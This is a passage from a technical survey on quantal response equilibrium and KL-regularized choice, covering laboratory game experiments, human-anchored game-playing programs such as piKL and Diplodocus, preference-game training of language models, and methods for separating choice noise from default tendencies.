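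Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, built a framework that includes both quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and cognitive hierarchy. In heterogeneous QRE, players have different values of λ, and everyone knows how these values are distributed. In truncated QRE, players also underestimate how precise the others are. Cognitive hierarchy, where players above level 0 respond exactly, is a limiting case of truncated QRE.

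The models were tested on the choices of 74 students who played each of 17 games once. The table measures fit by log-likelihood, on a scale where random choice scores 0 percent and a model that matches every observed frequency scores 100 percent.

| Model | Separate parameters for each game | Same parameters for all games |
|---|---|---|
| QRE | 71% | 50% |
| Heterogeneous QRE | 72% | 53% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 82% | 33% |
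| Truncated QRE | 86% | 60% |

Letting λ differ between players improved the fit only slightly when players had correct beliefs about each other, and the improvement was not statistically significant in any single game. Truncated QRE, in which players underestimate others, improved the fit more, although it also has an extra parameter. Cognitive hierarchy fitted well only with separate parameters for each game. The QRE estimates of λ ranged from 0.03 to about 1 in 15 of the games and were infinite in the other two. Rogers and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that λ was the same in every game.

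Some of the games contained duplicate actions, which test the weakness Debreu illustrated with buses. In one version of matching pennies, each player had two identical copies of the second action. QRE predicted that row players would choose the two copies a combined 49 percent of the time, but they did so only 22 percent of the time. Column players chose them 29 percent of the time, against a predicted 67 percent. People evidently did not treat each copy as a separate option. A non-uniform default could correct for this, but these estimates of λ, like nearly all others from games, assume a uniform one.

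The same students also made 1,850 decisions in a betting game. They took 5.5 percent of the bets they knew would lose and 96.7 percent of those they knew would win. The best-fitting QRE predicted 12.9 and 78.7 percent. With the λ that suited the harder decisions, where players had to work out what their opponents knew, the model predicted too many mistakes when the right choice was obvious.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, judged models on held-out data, because a flexible model can fit the data used to estimate it and still predict poorly. They combined ten published datasets on two-player games and compared QRE with four other behavioral models and a model based on Nash equilibrium. The five behavioral models predicted better than Nash equilibrium. Quantal level-k, which combines the logit rule with limited levels of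 reasoning, predicted best overall and was best or nearly best on each dataset separately. But its parameter estimates did not make sense as descriptions of how people reason, which led Wright and Leyton-Brown to a simpler model, quantal cognitive hierarchy, that predicted even better with fewer parameters. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019) still described quantal cognitive hierarchy as the state of the art for games that people play only once.

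These results favor the logit response but not the assumption that people correctly anticipate one another's noise. But the datasets contain only unrepeated games, where players have no chance to learn what others do. Ochs's subjects played dozens of rounds, so correct beliefs are more plausible in his experiment.

### Does λ carry over between games?

A single λ has fit people's choices across some closely related games. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name an amount, both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it also gets a bonus. Nash equilibrium predicts the lowest possible amount whatever the bonus, but people name high amounts when the bonus is small and lower ones as it grows. Haile and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which Capra and coauthors explained this pattern with one noise distribution. They also list evidence against a common distribution, including a formal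 test that rejected it and a report by Camerer and coauthors that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games. Other studies found that the best-fitting λ changes as players gain experience.

Payoff scale seems to be part of the explanation. Under the logit rule, a 25-cent advantage has the same effect on choices whether the stakes are pennies or hundreds of dollars. Goeree and colleagues point out in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that errors of that size are much more plausible when the stakes are high. They discuss an alternative rule in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its payoff raised to a power. Multiplying all payoffs by 4 then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, much as in games A and C. This rule fitted laboratory choices better than the logit rule when payoffs ranged from a few dollars to several hundred.

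*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest test of whether λ is constant. The researchers generated 2,416 games with two actions per player and collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people online. Each person played 20 games without feedback, facing a new opponent each time, and could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents based on one randomly selected game.

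To see how much of the behavior was predictable, they trained a neural network to predict choice frequencies directly from the payoffs. They then scored other models by "completeness", where 0 percent means predicting no better than random choice and 100 percent means predicting as well as the network. They computed all scores on games the models had not been fitted to.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
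| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 reasoning with logit noise and risk aversion, same parameters in every game | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with noise and beliefs about others' noise that vary by game | 96% |
| Level of reasoning also varies by game | 97% |

A model with one λ captures most of what is predictable about these choices, and letting λ depend on the game captures most of the rest. Variation in people's own noise mattered more than variation in their beliefs about others' noise. The games are small and the stakes low, but λ's dependence on the game agrees with older experiments, where estimates of λ were unstable. Developers therefore have no single human λ that they could invert to get a humanlike β.

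Zhu and colleagues also looked for features of a game that predict its λ. Choices were noisier in games that required more steps of reasoning or harder trade-offs between actions, and the size and spread of the payoffs also helped predict λ. They combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. The link between payoffs and choices was again weaker in games with a high index. People also took longer over these games and felt less certain of their decisions, although the correlations with the index were only 0.23 and 0.24.

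## Regularized choosers facing each other in games

Most laboratory estimates of λ assume a uniform default. Researchers who build game-playing programs have instead given each player a default learned from records of human games. The result is a version of QRE in which every player is a KL-regularized chooser.

### The equilibrium condition

Suppose each player $i$ maximizes expected payoff minus $\beta_i$ times the KL divergence from a default $\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}$. If we hold the other players' policies fixed, this is the single-chooser problem again, with the expected payoff $\bar u_i(a, \pi_{-i})$ of each action in place of the reward. In an anchored equilibrium, every player's policy solves this problem at once:

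$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}(a)\, \exp(\bar u_i(a, \pi_{-i})/\beta_i)}{Z_i}$$

If the defaults are uniform, they cancel, leaving logit QRE with $\lambda_i = 1/\beta_i$.

Suppose two people walk toward each other in a corridor, and each steps to their own left or right. Both get a payoff of 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they collide. By default, each goes left 80 percent of the time. At β = 1, someone who expects the other to follow the default goes left 88 percent of the time. But the other person also goes left more often than the default, which makes left even more attractive, and in equilibrium each goes left 90 percent of the time. The table gives the probability of going left in every equilibrium.

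| β | Even default | Default of 80% left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2%, 50% or 98% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 1%, 50% or 99% | 4%, 25% or 99.8% |

With an even default and a low β, going left and going right are both stable conventions, and the payoffs favor neither. At β = 0.25, the uneven default determines which convention people settle on, but at β = 0.2, payoffs matter enough that both people can settle on going right despite their defaults.

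Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium*, study a broader family of games, in which players can face other convex penalties for departing from a base distribution. An equilibrium always exists. Their condition for uniqueness, from Rosen (1965), is roughly that each player's own penalty outweighs the influence of the other players' choices. In the corridor game, any β above 1/2 ensures a single equilibrium, whatever the default, because a change in one person's probability then causes a smaller change in the other's. Unlike KL, a penalty on total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero. Zhao, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Decentralized Learning of Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium*, let each player have a different penalty and give a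 method for the players to learn the equilibrium separately.

### Why zero-sum games are easier

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the anchored equilibrium is unique for every positive β. Adding each player's penalty to the other's payoff makes the penalized game zero-sum too, and it doesn't change either player's incentives because players cannot affect each other's penalties. In a zero-sum game, if $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both equilibria, so is $(x', y)$. Then $x$ and $x'$ are both optimal against $y$. Since the KL-regularized objective has only one maximum, $x$ and $x'$ must be the same policy, and the same argument shows that $y = y'$.

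The penalty also makes the equilibrium easier to find. When two players repeatedly adjust their policies toward higher payoffs without a penalty, they can chase each other in circles indefinitely. Sokota and colleagues add a pull toward the default, which they call a magnet. If $q_t(a)$ is the current expected payoff of action $a$ and η is the step size, each player's update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)^{\beta\eta}\, e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\beta\eta)}$$

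Setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ gives the anchored logit rule, so the equilibrium is the only fixed point. Sokota and colleagues proved that with a small enough step size η, a bound on the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + βη at every step. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, η can be as large as β. At that step size, the bound halves in about three steps when β = 0.5 and about 70 when β = 0.1.

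A heavier penalty speeds up the calculation but moves the answer further from Nash equilibrium. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player in the anchored equilibrium could gain at most β log(1/$p$) by switching to another policy, where $p$ is the smallest probability in that player's default policy. If $p$ is 1 percent, the maximum gain is 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.046 at β = 0.01.

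The penalty can also reduce the amount of data needed when the payoffs are unknown. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* that, for players learning from $n$ recorded games, the loss from imperfect policies falls in proportion to 1/$n$, compared with 1/√$n$ in earlier results. The loss falls faster because, as for a single chooser, small errors near the optimum cause little loss. Nayak, Yang and colleagues, in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, find a similar advantage for players who learn as they play, but it disappears as β approaches zero.

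### Predicting human moves in Hanabi, chess and Go

Programs that learn by playing themselves can become very strong but often play in ways that people find strange. Programs that imitate human moves are more familiar but tend to be weaker than the players they imitate. Jacob and colleagues tried to get both strength and familiarity with piKL, a method that searches for good moves using an imitation policy as the default. They compared piKL's choices with real human moves, which also tests how well the anchored rule describes people.

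The cleanest test is in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can score up to 25 points together. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games. To value a move, they simulated the rest of the game many times, with both players following the imitation policy, and averaged the scores. They then applied the anchored logit rule. Accuracy is how often the rule's most likely move was the one the person made. The scores come from games in which both players used the rule.

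| β, in points | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 10 | Slightly above 63.6% | 15.2 |
| Imitation policy alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |

The first row also gives the accuracy of the plain logit rule at every positive temperature, because that rule's most likely move is always the one with the highest value. Payoffs alone therefore predict these human moves poorly, and most of the accuracy comes from the default. Adding payoffs to the default barely improves prediction (the gain at β = 10 is within the margin of error), but it raises the score considerably, to close to the human average of 15.9 at β = 10.

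Much of the imitation policy's weakness comes from occasional bad moves. It scores 19.7 if it always takes its most likely move instead of sampling. The payoff term makes low-payoff moves less likely, which affects the score more than accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the most likely move.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that explores promising lines of play. One setting controls how closely the search follows the imitation policy, with higher values keeping it closer. This setting acts approximately like the coefficient on a KL penalty, but with the divergence reversed. The results therefore support anchoring in general rather than the logit formula. The table gives accuracy in predicting human moves.

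| Players | Imitation alone | Setting 5 | Setting 2 | Setting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small but well outside the margin of error for the stronger players. The best setting is lower for chess players rated 1900 than for those rated 1100, as we would expect if better players respond more precisely to differences in value. At some settings, the regularized policy also won more than 90 percent of games against the imitation policy while predicting human moves better than it did.

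### Diplomacy

Neither of these tests required calculating an equilibrium with simultaneous choices. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and move at the same time, so the value of a move depends on what the others are about to do. Players need one another's help to advance, but they cannot exchange messages in the version that Jacob and colleagues studied.

For each turn, their program took up to 30 likely actions for each player from an imitation policy. It then simulated the turn repeatedly, updating every player's policy based on the average payoffs so far and the default policy. The table shows the program's average score against six copies of the imitation policy. If all seven players were equally strong, each would average 14.3 percent.

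| β | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0 | 46.5% |

At β = 0.1, the program predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy and played better. With a lighter penalty of 0.001, it played better and predicted people more accurately than with no penalty. Assuming that the other players will play sensibly but not unusually seems to help the program predict their moves. Unlike in chess and Go, the penalty did not clearly improve on the imitation policy's accuracy at any strength. The proof of uniqueness doesn't cover games with seven players, so the program's answer may depend on how it searches.

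*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) replaces the single β with a range of values. Its program, Diplodocus, models each opponent as drawn at random from a population in which some players stay close to human habits and others pursue payoff more freely. This resembles heterogeneous QRE with a learned default. Diplodocus itself plays at a low temperature, so it predicts human habits in others without being bound by them.

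Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different temperatures, played against a varied population of other programs. In a separate 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six people.

| Program | Assumption about other players | Score against programs | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored to human play, at various β | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored to human play, at various β | 29% | 26% |
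| BRBot | Follow a fixed imitation policy | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | Play as it does, with no human data | 13% | 13% |

The difference between Diplodocus and BRBot shows the value of the equilibrium calculation. BRBot is a single chooser with payoffs fixed by the imitation policy. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the imitation policy is more likely than people to make very bad moves, so BRBot learns to exploit blunders that real opponents seldom make. The evidence comes mainly from games against other programs, and five of the eight baseline programs used the same kind of anchored search as Diplodocus. In the human tournament, standard errors of about 4 percentage points were too large to separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best human players.

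DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where self-play can find a strong policy without information about anyone's habits. With seven players, many conventions are possible, as in the corridor, and DORA learned ones that people don't use. A similar program that started with the imitation policy but had no penalty still drifted from human moves during training, and scored only 15 percent against the other programs.

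### Driving and robotics

Conventions also matter in driving. *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (Lidard, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to vehicles and other robots that plan around one another. In KLGame, its method, each agent minimizes the cost of its route plus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, which can come from a model trained to predict human driving. At β = 0, the agents play an ordinary game with deterministic strategies.

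The actions are continuous quantities, such as acceleration, but the formula still has a simple solution when costs are quadratic, the dynamics are linear and the reference policy is a normal distribution. Suppose drivers' usual speeds on a bend are normally distributed with a mean of 10 meters per second and a standard deviation of 2, and the cost of a speed $v$ is $(v - 6)^2/2$. Multiplying the normal density by $\exp(-\text{cost}/\beta)$ and normalizing gives another normal distribution, with mean 8 at β = 4 and 6.8 at β = 1. In a game, the best speed for one car also depends on the other cars' speeds, so the planner has to solve for all the distributions together.

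Real traffic rarely fits these assumptions. A driver at a junction may go first or yield, so a good reference policy needs two peaks, and averaging them could produce a dangerous action in between. Lidard and colleagues handle such cases by repeatedly approximating them with the simple problem. In simulations based on Waymo's driving data, they found that KLGame made better use of the reference policy than methods without the penalty.

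### Language models in preference games

The equilibrium condition matters only if a policy's payoff depends on another policy. With an ordinary reward model, the payoff of a response is $r(y)$ whatever any other model writes, so each policy can be optimized separately and the condition reduces to the single-chooser formula.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, create this dependence by replacing the reward model with a preference model. It takes two responses and estimates the probability $P(y \succ y')$ that a random person would prefer the first. Two policies then play a game in which each tries to write the preferred response and pays a KL penalty for leaving the same reference policy. The two probabilities of winning sum to 1, so the argument for zero-sum games applies and the equilibrium is unique. The players are also in identical positions,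 so they must use the same policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta)}{Z}$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi^*)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats a response from $\pi^*$. The policy is an anchored logit chooser whose payoffs depend on its own behavior.

The difference is greatest when preferences form a cycle, which no reward function can represent. In an example adapted from Munos and colleagues, 30 percent of people prefer B to A, 35 percent prefer A to C, and 35 percent prefer C to B. Each person is indifferent between the options in the other two pairs. B beats A 65 percent of the time, while A beats C and C beats B 67.5 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives A, B and C rewards of about 0.03, −0.03 and 0. The table shows the resulting policies with a uniform reference policy.

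| β | Reward model: A, B, C | Preference game: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34%, 32%, 33% | 34%, 33%, 33% |
| 0.1 | 45%, 23%, 32% | 36%, 33%, 32% |
| 0.01 | 96%, 0.1%, 3% | 35%, 35%, 30% |

Munos and colleagues compare the bottom of this table in its extreme form, without a penalty. The reward model then leads to a policy that always answers A, and a small change in the population would make it always answer B. They consider the mixed policy better aligned with a diverse population. But the contrast depends on β. With a heavy penalty, both policies stay close to the reference, so the choice between a reward and a game hardly matters. (The same β is not equally strong in the two columns, because rewards are log-odds and the game's payoffs are probabilities.)

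If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the game without a penalty has the same solution as maximizing reward, since the response with the highest reward beats every other. With a penalty, the solutions can differ because winning probabilities level off as the reward gap grows. They would be the same if the payoff were the log-odds of winning, $r(y) - r(y')$, because the opponent's term $r(y')$ is the same for all of the player's responses and so doesn't affect the player's choice.

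Munos and colleagues tried several ways of training models to summarize text and used Google's PaLM 2 to judge the summaries. A model trained against a fixed opponent, the reference policy, won 94 percent of comparisons with that policy but only 15 percent with a model trained on an ordinary reward. A model trained against a blend of its own current policy and a little of the reference policy won 60 percent of comparisons with the reward-trained model. Success against a fixed opponent was therefore a poor guide to performance against better ones, much as it was for BRBot. Munos and colleagues caution that they did not tune the methods to compare games fairly with reward models.

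*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties within this kind of game, starting from a self-play method with no penalty for leaving the reference policy. In each round, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a small preference model compared them. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, an open language model, after three rounds. The win rate is from AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, and is adjusted for response length. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's responses to the same prompt overlap, so lower scores mean more variety.

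| Penalty | Win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>) | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| KL in both directions | 35.4% | 0.714 |

More training did not close the gap. The best result from nine rounds without a penalty was 29.2 percent. On two other models, the usual KL penalty worked best. It raised the win rate from 38.8 to 43.7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 50.5 to 51.8 percent for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

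When the reversed penalty, KL(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π), was used alone on Mistral-7B, strengthening it made responses shorter and lowered the unadjusted win rate. The reversed penalty alone also fails a condition in Tang and colleagues' proof that training converges to the equilibrium, although combining it with enough of the usual penalty satisfies the condition. They suggest that the penalties helped because the reference policy compensated for errors in the preference model. Ziegler and colleagues gave the same practical reason for using the penalty with a reward model, and it would apply even if three rounds of training left the policies far from equilibrium.

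## Telling temperature apart from the default

If an analyst assumes a uniform default when the true one is uneven, someone who responds strongly to payoffs can look indifferent to them, or even seem to prefer the worse option. To separate the two influences, start from the log-odds that the anchored logit rule implies for two options, A and B:

$$\log \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \log \frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)} + \frac{u(B) - u(A)}{\beta}$$

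Here $\pi_0$ is the default distribution. If we vary the payoffs while holding β and $\pi_0$ fixed, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are linear in their payoff difference, with slope 1/β. The intercept is the log ratio of the two options' probabilities under $\pi_0$, which is also the log-odds when the payoffs are equal.

### Two choices at different stakes

Suppose a person's default is to choose A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and β = 1. The table shows two problems in which B has a higher payoff than A.

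| Payoffs of A and B | Log-odds of B | Probability of B | λ if we assume a uniform default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1.39 + 1 = −0.39 | 40% | −0.39 |
| 0 and 3 | −1.39 + 3 = 1.61 | 83% | 0.54 |

An analyst who sees only the first problem and assumes a uniform default gets a negative λ, as if the person disliked higher payoffs. With the same assumption, the second problem alone gives a λ of about half the true value of 1. Fitting a single λ to equal numbers of choices from both problems gives about 0.40, which predicts that the person chooses B 60 percent of the time in the first problem and 77 percent in the second.

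If we treat the default as unknown, we can recover both the temperature and the default from the two problems together. The log-odds rise by 2 when B's payoff advantage rises by 2, so the slope is 1. Extending the line back to a payoff difference of zero gives an intercept of −1.39. The default odds of choosing B are therefore one to four, a probability of 20 percent.

A line can be drawn through any two points, so this calculation doesn't test whether the rule is right. A third problem can test it. If the rule is right, the person should choose B 65 percent of the time when the payoffs are 0 and 2. With more than two options, two problems are enough for a test, because each pair of options has its own intercept but all pairs must share one slope.

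Identification assumes unlimited data, but estimates from real samples are uncertain. With 100 choices in each problem, the standard error of the slope is about 0.17, and a 95 percent confidence interval for B's default probability runs from roughly 12 to 32 percent. Adding a problem in which both options have the same payoff would measure the default directly.

Removing options from the menu does not help, because with a fixed default, the odds between any two remaining options stay the same. New menus provide information about β only if they change the options' payoffs.

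### When the payoffs are unknown

In the example, the analyst knew the payoffs. Without that knowledge, some combinations of parameters are impossible to tell apart.

The first problem is that choices determine only the ratio of payoff to β, because multiplying every payoff and β by 10 leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Laboratory economists avoid this problem by paying in money, which fixes the unit. Researchers who study commuters or shoppers have no such unit, because they want to learn how much people value time or comfort.

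Suppose that, for one group of commuters, the estimated utility of a trip falls by 0.1 for each minute of travel and by 0.5 for each dollar of cost. For another group, the estimates are 0.2 and 1. The second group may care twice as much about both time and money, or it may care as much as the first group and choose with half as much noise. Under either explanation, both groups would pay 20 cents to save a minute, because the ratio of the two estimates is the same.

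Econometricians usually set the scale to 1 and estimate the remaining coefficients. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, warns that the scale still exists even though the data do not identify it, which matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. If choices are noisier there than in the original data, the estimated coefficients will overstate how sensitive people are to every variable in the model.

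We can estimate the *ratio* of two groups' precisions if we assume that the groups have the same tastes. All the coefficients should then differ by a common factor, which is 2 in the commuter example. If no single factor fits, tastes must differ as well. A 1993 paper by Swait and Louviere is part of a line of research that relates scale to measured variables, such as the choice environment. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose accept this approach but caution that taste differences the model omits can still be mistaken for differences in scale.

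Hess and Rose mainly criticize models in which both precision and tastes vary randomly from person to person. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) presents one such model and compares it with simpler ones on ten data sets. Hess and Rose argue that these models cannot separate the two kinds of variation. If only precision varied, people who cared more about time would also care more about cost, in the same proportion. But the time and cost coefficients can also be correlated because some people care strongly about both. Any improvement in fit therefore shows only that the model's distribution of coefficients is more flexible. Hess and Train (2017) similarly point out that standard models already allow for differences in precision if all their coefficients can be correlated.

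The second problem is that a fixed bonus for one option can look the same as an uneven default. Suppose the person in the earlier example has a uniform default but gets an extra 1.39 units of satisfaction from choosing A, whatever it pays. At β = 1, this adds the same −1.39 to the log-odds of B as the uneven default did. Varying the money payoffs cannot separate the two explanations, because both affect only the intercept. The difference matters if we want to know what is good for the person, because only the bonus makes choosing A better for them.

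Changing β can distinguish the bonus from an uneven default. If β falls to 0.5, the bonus counts for twice as much, and the person chooses B only 6 percent of the time when the money payoffs are equal. With an uneven default, the person still chooses B 20 percent of the time.

### Changes in stakes can also change β or the default

The two-stakes method assumes that β is the same in both problems. But in the matching pennies experiments, quadrupling every payoff did not make people more precise. Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, reviews evidence that people choose consistently across tasks when the range of possible payoffs is the same. He derives contextual logit, a version of the logit rule in which precision can depend on this range.

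Suppose β is proportional to the payoff range, so it rises from 1 to 3 when B's payoff rises from 1 to 3. The person then chooses B 40 percent of the time in both problems. The line is flat, so the analyst concludes that payoffs have no influence and that B's default probability is 40 percent.

Swapping the payoffs avoids this difficulty because the range stays the same. In the first problem, A has a payoff of 0 and B has a payoff of 1, and in the second these are reversed. The log-odds of B are −0.39 in the first problem and −2.39 in the second, or probabilities of 40 and 8 percent. The average of the two log-odds is the intercept, −1.39, and half their difference is the precision, 1.

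Swapping the payoffs works only if the default stays attached to the option's label or position. It might not in Matějka and McKay's theory of costly information, where the person chooses the default. Breitmoser's summary of the theory explains that this default reflects the person's prior beliefs, which depend on what outcomes are possible. An experimenter who announces new stakes can therefore also change the default.

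The earlier example of a train and a bus shows how large the error can be. The train has a payoff of 0.6, the bus has a payoff of 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, and the price of information, β, is 1. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on choices as halving β.

| Payoffs | Default probability of the bus | Probability of the bus when it is fast | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 13% | −1.89 |
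| Doubled | 31% | 50% | −0.01 |

The payoff advantage of a fast bus rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the log-odds of choosing it rise by 1.88. Much of that rise comes from a change in the default. An analyst who assumes the default stayed fixed attributes the whole rise to the payoff, and so estimates a precision of 4.7 instead of 1 and a default probability of 2 percent for the bus.

Comparing fast and slow buses *within* one set of stakes gives the right precision and default. The traveler knows that both are possible, so the default is the same in either case. With the original payoffs, the log-odds are −1.89 when the bus is fast and −2.89 when it is slow. The payoffs differ by 1, so the precision is 1, and the intercept gives a default of 9 percent. Payoff variation is therefore useful if people anticipate it and their beliefs about it stay constant during the experiment.

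### Round numbers in dictator games

Some parts of a default are easier to observe because they depend on how the options look. For example, in a dictator game, where one player divides tokens with a passive recipient, people often choose round numbers. This can distort estimates of how generous they are.

Breitmoser (2017), in *Discrete Choice with Presentation Effects*, compares two experiments in which each token was worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. In one, givers had 60 tokens, and giving away 20 made the payoffs equal. In the other, they had 100 tokens, and equality required giving away 33 or 34. Equal payoffs were a common choice only in the first experiment, where the number to give was round. If we ignored the effect of round numbers, we might conclude that the first group cared more about equality.

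Breitmoser's model adds a measure of how noticeable each option is, called focality:

$$P(x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda u_x + \kappa \phi_x)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda u_j + \kappa \phi_j)}$$

Here $\phi_x$ is the focality of option $x$, and κ measures its influence. The factor $\exp(\kappa\phi_x)$ acts as a default probability. Breitmoser derives the formula without assuming a distribution for the noise. The main requirements are that every option has a positive probability, that choices satisfy Luce's axiom, and that adding a constant to every utility or every focality leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Utility and focality must also be the only systematic influences on choice.

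He then proves that we can recover both influences, even without knowing how people value the payoffs, by moving payoffs across labels. In a second task, the experimenter keeps the list of labels but moves every payoff down one place and the last payoff to the top. Across the two tasks, each payoff appears under two labels, and each label with two payoffs. These overlaps link the whole list, so two tasks are enough to determine utility and focality up to their origin and unit.

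Reversing the list, a common way to control for order effects, does not generally work. The payoffs at the two ends only trade places, so if people favor both ends of a list, we can't tell whether they chose those payoffs for their value or their position.

Breitmoser tested the model on four published dictator experiments. In three, people entered a number, and in the fourth they used a graphical interface that did not show the number of tokens. He ranked multiples of 100 as the roundest numbers, then other multiples of 50, then multiples of 10, then multiples of 5. The table compares his model with the plain logit rule on a scale where uniform random choice scores 0 and matching every observed frequency scores 100 percent. To predict each experiment, he took people's preferences and precision from the other experiments, and only the pull of round numbers from that experiment.

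| Experiments | Fit: plain logit | Fit: with focality | Prediction: plain logit | Prediction: with focality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 8 or 10 choices per person | 65% | 89% | 44% | 85% |
| One with 2 choices per person | 34% | 83% | 18% | 79% |
| Graphical interface, 50 choices per person | 61% | 62% | 41% | 58% |

The last row is the most informative about preferences. With no visible round numbers, focality barely improves the fit, but preferences estimated from the other experiments predict these choices much better if the estimates account for focality. Under the plain logit rule, the estimates of generosity or selfishness had included part of the pull of round numbers.

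Adding focality also made the estimates of altruism more alike. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, the averages across the four experiments ranged from −0.07 to 0.50 under plain logit and from 0.02 to 0.23 with focality. The plain logit rule failed seven of eight tests of whether estimates agreed between experiments at a strict significance level, while the model with focality failed one. The published version, *Controlling for presentation effects in choice* (Breitmoser, 2021), also reports that preference estimates became consistent across experiments.

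The remaining inconsistency involved the experiment with two choices per person. A token in that experiment was always worth the same to both players, so the design lacked the independent variation in payoffs and labels that the identification result requires.

Breitmoser ranked the round numbers after seeing which numbers people chose in these experiments, although the ranking also agrees with research on surveys. The test is therefore stronger for the preference estimates than for the ranking. Unlike the unstable estimates of λ from more varied games, precision carried over well between the four experiments, perhaps because they all used the same kind of decision.

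### Varying the time to decide

A different approach changes β instead of the payoffs. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2022), in *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery*, study how choices change with the time available. Someone in a hurry may pick a snack by brand and price, but with more time can read the label. In the notation used here, their model for a deadline of $t$ seconds is

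$$P_t(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\exp(u(a)/\beta(t))}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\exp(u(b)/\beta(t))}$$

Only β depends on the deadline. With no time to deliberate, β is infinite and the person follows the default. If β falls to zero as the deadline becomes very long, the person always chooses one of the best options.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues identify exactly which patterns of choice fit this formula. Their first conditions apply to each deadline separately. Every option must have a positive probability, choices must satisfy Luce's axiom, and probabilities must change smoothly between similar options. These conditions give each option a strength at each deadline, but they do not relate its strength at four seconds to its strength at twelve.

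The connection is simplest without a default. The *consistency* axiom requires that if people choose A over B more often than C over D at one deadline, they also do so at every other deadline. Together with the earlier conditions, this axiom is equivalent to the plain logit rule with fixed utilities and a β that depends on time. The paper calls such a collection of choice probabilities a multinomial logit process.

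An uneven default violates consistency. Suppose someone's default probabilities for chips, yogurt and nuts are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the snacks' utilities are 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the probability of choosing each other snack over chips, with the log-odds in parentheses.

| Choice | No time | Short deadline (β = 1) | Long deadline (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt over chips | 33% (−0.69) | 58% (0.31) | 79% (1.31) |
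| Nuts over chips | 14% (−1.79) | 55% (0.21) | 90% (2.21) |

At the short deadline, yogurt beats chips more often than nuts do, but at the long deadline the order is reversed. The person's tastes are the same at both deadlines, but the default gives nuts a lower probability than yogurt.

To remove the head start, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues subtract the log-odds at zero deliberation time. They call the difference the weight of evidence:

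$$w_t(a,b) = \log\frac{P_t(a,b)}{P_t(b,a)} - \log\frac{P_0(a,b)}{P_0(b,a)}$$

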